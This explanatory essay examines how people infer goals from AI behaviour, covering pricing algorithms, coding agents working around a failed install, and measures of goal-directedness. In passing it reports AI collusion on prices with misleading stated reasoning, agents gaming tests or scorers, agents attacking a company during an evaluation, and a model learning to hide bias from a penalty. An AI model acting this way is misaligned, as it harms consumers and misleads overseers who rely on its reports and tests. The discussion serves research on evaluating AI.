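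A model's statements can mislead in either direction. When asked, ChatGPT said it would not lead a merchant into collusion. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine models and found that accurate reasoning and competitive pricing don't go together. The model that colluded most reported its cooperative intent accurately, although its stated reasoning did not match the structure of its decisions. High prices are also easier to bring down than the forced-cut experiments might suggest. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that a plain one-sentence instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices to about 1.03 to 1.05, close to cost and below the competitive level. If keeping prices high had been these models' own aim, that instruction was enough to override it.

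### A shopper, a regulator and an experimenter

A shopper who pays 1.78 sees only that price. She doesn't know the cost or what the price would have been under competition, and she can't judge a route from a single price.

A regulator can learn very little from years of prices in a settled market. Nearly two-thirds of the sessions in the 2020 experiment ended in constant prices, and most of the rest alternated between two pairs of prices. If the threat of punishment works, no program cuts its price and none is punished, so the regulator sees the same constant prices whether the programs deter each other or have merely stopped exploring. Real markets are sometimes disturbed, for example by a new competitor or a rise in costs, but a price cut may then be a sensible response to the disturbance. A regulator who can't see a firm's costs can't easily tell such a response from cheating or retaliation.

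An experimenter can force an algorithm to cut or raise its price, swap its partners or remove its memory. Calvano and colleagues propose that competition agencies obtain firms' algorithms and test them in this way, which they could never do with human managers. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* warns that checking whether an algorithm uses its rivals' past prices can miss collusion, and proposes holding the rivals' strategies fixed while one algorithm learns again. If that algorithm finds a way to exploit its rivals, the rivals were not pricing competitively. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso would take a similar result as a sign that the rivals' threats don't deter. So two economists who had the programs and agreed on how they behaved could still disagree about the purpose of that behaviour.

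All these economists had theories of cartels in mind before they looked at a price, so they are a poor guide to what a shopper would think. Werner's participants weren't onlookers either, because they set prices against the algorithms and had something at stake. A test with onlookers could show them the forced price cut and the return to a high price, then ask what will happen when one seller has to *raise* its price. People who think the programs have the goal of keeping prices high should expect the other seller to raise its price too or leave it unchanged. Those who expect another price war would be right, but they would need a different explanation of what the programs were doing.

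## Coding agents that find another way when one is blocked

A coding agent can respond to trouble in many more ways than a pricing program, which can only change a number. It is a language model connected to a computer, where it reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps until it stops and reports back. When a command fails, the agent can try something else, and it often explains the change of plan in fluent English.

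### Three ways to read a date

Suppose a shop has a program that prepares its invoices, and 40 automatic tests that check the results. Somebody recently changed the program to read dates with a library, a package of ready-made code that has to be downloaded. The shop's owner tells a coding agent to make all the tests pass. The agent tries to install the library, but the server that supplies it is offline. The owner runs the same job three times from the same starting point.

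- In one run, the agent uses a different date library that is already on the machine.
- In another, it writes its own short function for reading dates.
- In another, it restores last month's version of the program, which needed no library.

All 40 tests pass each time.

Here a state includes the installed libraries as well as the files, and moves are measured by the time they take. The obstacle is the offline server, and the end state is any state where all the tests pass. Suppose installing the library would have taken one minute, restoring the old version takes two, switching libraries takes four and writing a function takes eight.

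Csibra's box finished at the same spot whichever side it passed on, but the three runs leave different code behind. They reach the same end only if the observer describes that end as "all the tests pass" rather than by what the files contain.

Efficiency and variety also conflict here. Judged by time, restoring the old version is the only efficient route once the server is down. An observer has to count the other two runs as wasteful, unless the agent was pursuing something that the old version wouldn't provide. The outage forced the agent to give up on installing the library, but it didn't determine which of the three detours the agent took. Chance may explain some of that variety, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness.

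### What a code change, a log and a transcript show

The owner may not see any of this as it happens. Programmers often check an agent's work by reading the final code change, which lists the lines the agent added and removed. She could also read the command log, or a full transcript that includes the agent's written reasoning.

| | Final code change | Command log | Transcript with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
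| Obstacle | Missing | An error message | The error message and the agent's account of it |
| Change of route | Missing | A failed install, then edits | The same, with an explanation |
| Effort | Number of changed lines | Number and length of commands | The same, plus the amount of reasoning |
| Routes not taken | Missing | Only those the agent tried and dropped | Also those it mentions |
| End state | Test results, if someone attaches them | The last test run | Test results and a stated aim |
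| Human features | Few | Few | Fluent sentences, often with "I" |

If the owner sees only the code change, the home-made date function looks pointless, like a detour around a wall she can't see. She can recognize equifinality only if she compares several code changes and knows that the tests passed after each one. The log shows the obstacle, so it is the closest of the three to the animation of a circle and a barrier. But it may not show that another date library was available, so she still can't tell whether writing a function was the shortest remaining route.

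The transcript fills some of these gaps, but it may also include the agent's own statement of what it is trying to do, which is a cue unrelated to routes. Models differ greatly in how often they state their aims. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) reports on matches of the board game Risk between several models. A search of 946 saved plans found explicit mentions of the final objective in 58.5 per cent of the plans by Google's Gemini, 3.1 per cent of those by Anthropic's Claude, 1.4 per cent of those by Kimi and 0.4 per cent of those by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Someone who relied on stated aims would see a goal in most of Gemini's plans and in hardly any of GPT-5.1's, although both were playing the same game.

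Models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when they explicitly mentioned the objective, compared with 4.1 on other turns. The difference may depend on which model was playing and how well it was already doing, because Gemini mentioned the objective far more than the others did, and in all its plans once it held 20 or more territories. The averages therefore don't show that models pursue a goal harder when they state it.

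### One detour, several goals

Passing the tests is only one goal that would explain the agent's detours. The agent might instead be trying to satisfy the owner, or to earn a score, since developers often train coding agents by rewarding them when tests pass. If these goals all make the same detours equally likely, seeing more detours makes an observer surer that the agent has some goal without showing which one.

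A detour is evidence of an agent's goal when different goals make different routes likely. Suppose the owner added the library because it can read French dates, which no test checks. The other library and the agent's own function can read them too, but last month's version can't. If the agent only wants the tests to pass, all three routes work. Under the formula that Baker and colleagues used for mazes, with β = 0.5 per minute, it should restore the old version 70.5 per cent of the time, switch libraries 26.0 per cent of the time and write a function 3.5 per cent of the time. If it wants to satisfy the owner and knows about the French invoices, restoring the old version no longer works, so it should switch libraries 88.1 per cent of the time and write a function 11.9 per cent of the time.

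Either of those two routes therefore favours the goal of satisfying the owner by about 3.4 to 1. Restoring the old version is strong evidence against that goal, unless nobody told the agent about the French invoices. The extra minutes, which looked wasteful when the goal was to make all the tests pass, are part of the evidence for a different goal.

Other changes to the situation would separate all three goals.

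| What changes | Goal is to pass the tests | Goal is to satisfy the owner | Goal is to earn a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library server goes offline | Finds another way | Finds another way | Finds another way |
| One test demands an invoice total that is plainly wrong | Makes the program produce the wrong total | Leaves the test failing and tells the owner | Makes the program produce the wrong total, if that test counts |
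| The agent learns that only ten of the tests count towards its score | Works on all 40 | Works on all 40 | May stop after the ten |

In July 2026, agents from OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. They could have been trying to get the answer keys, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked.

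An agent may also take a detour out of habit. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned response. Similarly, after thousands of failed installs in training, a coding agent may have learned to write a function whenever an install fails, whatever the function is for.

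Smith and colleagues describe a real case in which the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which got around the penalty. It might have planned this to hide the bias, or it might have learned a reflex of describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues suspect a reflex because the training was so narrow. They recommend placing a model in closely related situations, changing what it has reason to believe, and measuring how its actions change. The stock-price and pricing tests need similar interventions, but these interventions are much easier to carry out on a coding agent because an experimenter can copy the whole machine and change one file.

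### How much a goal helps to predict behaviour

Researchers have also tried to measure how goal-directed a system really is. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's test into a number. They ask how much better we predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n options, the measure is

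G = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln P(choice | goal, β) − ln(1/n)].

As in inverse planning, β measures how reliably the system chooses actions that serve the goal. The calculation uses the β that best predicts the behaviour, so a system that often chooses poorly can still count as goal-directed.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting model also gives this an 80 per cent chance, and the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. G is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

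The same calculation shows when a coding agent's detours are good evidence of a goal. Suppose the agent can take any of the three detours or give up, and the only goal we consider is passing the tests. If it takes each detour a third of the time and never gives up, G is ln(1/3) − ln(1/4), or 0.29. If the machine has no other date library and no old version of the program, only writing a function works, and G rises to ln 4, or 1.39, if the agent always does so. Reaching an end by several routes is therefore weak evidence by this measure when most routes lead there, but the evidence is much stronger when obstacles close all but one route and the agent still finds it.

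MacDermott and colleagues found this pattern in CliffWorld, a four-by-ten grid where an agent must walk from one corner to another without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. When they made the agent's moves more random, its measured goal-directedness fell towards zero. When they widened the goal from one square to up to four along each edge, the agent still played perfectly, but its score for that goal also fell because more ways of moving would have done well.

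The researchers then used an algorithm to search for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, and the score stayed high. The agent always went to the *nearest* goal squares, so it appeared to be pursuing only those. The high score correctly indicated strong goal-directedness, but the goal identified by the search was narrower than the one the researchers had set.

A coding agent's log is also not enough to calculate the measure, because someone must be able to try different behaviours in the same surroundings. The result depends on what the observer counts as an outcome. If she counts the agent's own actions as outcomes, any fully predictable system gets the highest score, since we can always say that it wanted to do what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little. They also warn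 that a false goal may predict behaviour well until the situation changes. For a coding agent, "pass the tests" might predict behaviour well until a test is wrong.

### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by calculating

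GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of the model's abilities − random result).

Suppose random towers average 15 cm and a model would build 17 cm towers if it used its measuring skill fully. If it actually builds 16.5 cm towers, its GD is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A weak model that uses its skill fully scores 1, even if its towers are poor.

To estimate what each model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every reading was off by a random amount, typically about a tenth of the block's height. The models took more measurements when finding a block's height was the whole task than when it was a step in building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro took one reading of each block, wrote that it should probably take more, and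 went ahead anyway.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, at or near full goal-directedness, while most other models fell short on at least some tasks. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than the others when it also had to work out which towers to build. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

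Two of the tests included setbacks. In one, each action had a one-in-five chance of turning into a random one, and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes appeared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high. In the other, a tower fell when it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The models that scored higher on the main measure also tended to rebuild more, except for the Gemini models. Rebuilding shows persistence, but a model can rebuild by repeating the same moves, so this test provides little evidence about whether models find new routes.

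The measure covers only the goal in the instructions. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish promptly, and the model might skip measurements in pursuit of that goal. As with the home-made date function, behaviour that looks half-hearted may be an efficient way to reach a different goal.

Everitt and colleagues tested these models in March and April 2025, and much has changed since. *Just Do It!?* (2025) reports nearly the opposite fault in agents that operate a computer. On average, the agents showed an intention to pursue their task regardless of safety, feasibility or reliability in 80.8 per cent of test cases. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, 63.3 per cent, and it carried the behaviour through in 38.9 per cent of cases. The researchers built the test around patterns of such behaviour, so these are not rates for ordinary work. The two findings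 are compatible, because a model can measure carelessly while pursuing a goal and still fail to abandon the goal when it should.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, move one square at a time through grids written out as text. In grids without walls, every step it took was optimal, but in the most maze-like grids only 66.6 per cent were. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference.

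When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. But when the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted steps were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. An observer who saw these detours might reasonably conclude that the model wanted keys, even though its instructions stated a different, simple goal.

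All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier. They tell us little about how today's strongest coding agents would score on either measure.

### A property of the agent or of the model we fit to it

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such measures don't reveal an objective property of a system. In their view, a score reflects only how well the system fits the formal model somebody has chosen for it.

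Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are less damaging than others. If there is no cheese in the grid, the mouse can do no better than wander at random, so its behaviour isn't evidence of whether it wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0 in that case, which seems a reasonable way to record a lack of evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that Everitt and colleagues' method could help when a system lacks the ability to reach a goal.

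Their point about how finely we describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, food in general, or cheese now but not tomorrow. We can always add another condition to a goal, and a measure can distinguish the two versions only when they lead to different behaviour. The coding agent may want all 40 tests to pass, or want them to pass before the owner loses interest. This problem affected an actual calculation in CliffWorld, where the algorithm ranked a narrower goal above the true one.

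They also object that the methods assume a single agent in surroundings that don't respond to it. If two mice race for the cheese and one turns away, the other has to decide whether that was a bluff. The calculation soon becomes unmanageable. The objection matters a great deal for two pricing programs but less for one agent repairing a program on its own machine.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, and they conclude that the same goal can take too many internal forms to be recognisable. That conclusion is too broad to rest on small networks and one way of reading them. Arghal and colleagues read the activity inside GPT-OSS-20B as it worked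 and recovered a rough map of the grid, which placed the goal on average less than two squares from its true position.

On average, 57.9 per cent of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the model's own map, so some of its wasteful moves may have been efficient given a mistaken map of the maze. Some of these matches will be luck, since two of the four directions are often equally good. The real grid also predicted the model's steps better overall, and changing the activity in a single layer did not change what the model did. Since the instructions include the location of the goal square, a system could also record it without using that record to choose its moves.

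Dennett would not object to a score that reflects only how well a goal fits the agent's behaviour, but someone who thinks a goal must exist inside the system would. Fit is not arbitrary on either view. If "satisfy the owner" predicts what the agent does when a test is wrong and "pass the tests" doesn't, that difference comes from the agent's behaviour, whoever calculates the score. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Their argument is strongest against a score presented without the list of goals that researchers compared.

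### What people respond to in an agent's record

People who read an agent's transcript see its detours, its fluent explanations and usually the label "agent" together. If they attribute a goal to it, any of the three might be the reason.

An experiment could separate the effects of the detour, the written reasons and the label by using eight versions of the invoice record. The program would take the same detour in all of them, but the library server would be offline in only half, so the detour would be unnecessary in the rest. Half would include written reasons, equally fluent whether or not anything had failed, and half would be bare logs. The program would be called an "agent" in half and a "script" in the others. Readers would then predict what the program will do when it faces the same job with the server online. Those who saw a necessary detour and took passing the tests to be the goal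 should expect the program to install the library, because that is the quickest way to pass. Those who saw an unnecessary detour should be less sure. If this difference appeared in bare logs labelled "script", neither the written reasons nor the word "agent" could explain it.

Recent studies have examined parts of this problem without varying the detour. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, isolated the effect of a label by keeping the words the same. Their 59 participants read short exchanges in Chinese, such as one in which somebody who has eaten fried chicken all day is told "You ate so healthily!" Participants who believed the replies came from an AI companion were less likely to call them ironic than those who believed they came from a person, and electrodes on the scalp recorded weaker responses of the kind linked to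 working out a speaker's intention. So fluent language doesn't guarantee that people will see a full intention behind it. However, the study used the label "AI companion", and the word "agent" might have a different effect.

Polite or sociable responses to a computer are also poor evidence of goal attribution. Rao and colleagues describe an older experiment by Nass and colleagues, in which people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when another computer did. People may do this out of social habit, without thinking the computer wants praise.

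*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closer to the question of means and ends. Participants read that a user had told an AI to make money and that the AI had done so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, 50 participants rated the AI's causal role at 80.4 on average and the user's at 42.2. Of their explanations, 26 per cent mentioned intention or foresight and 20 per cent mentioned autonomy.

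In a second study, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| Who decided | AI's causal role | User's causal role |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| The AI chose both | 78.1 | 48.0 |

Participants rated the AI higher when it chose its own means, but choosing its own goal as well made no significant further difference. Another version of the story split the AI into a language model and an "agentic" component, and participants gave the agentic component the larger causal role. The "agentic" label may not be the reason, because the two components also came at different points in the chain of events.

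An agent that takes a detour has likewise chosen its own means, so these results suggest that detours could affect how people judge it. But nothing blocked the AI in the story, and it chose a criminal way to carry out an innocent request, so participants may have been responding to the wrongdoing. They were also judging causes and blame, and a person can hold a program responsible for a theft without having any idea what it would do if its first method were blocked.
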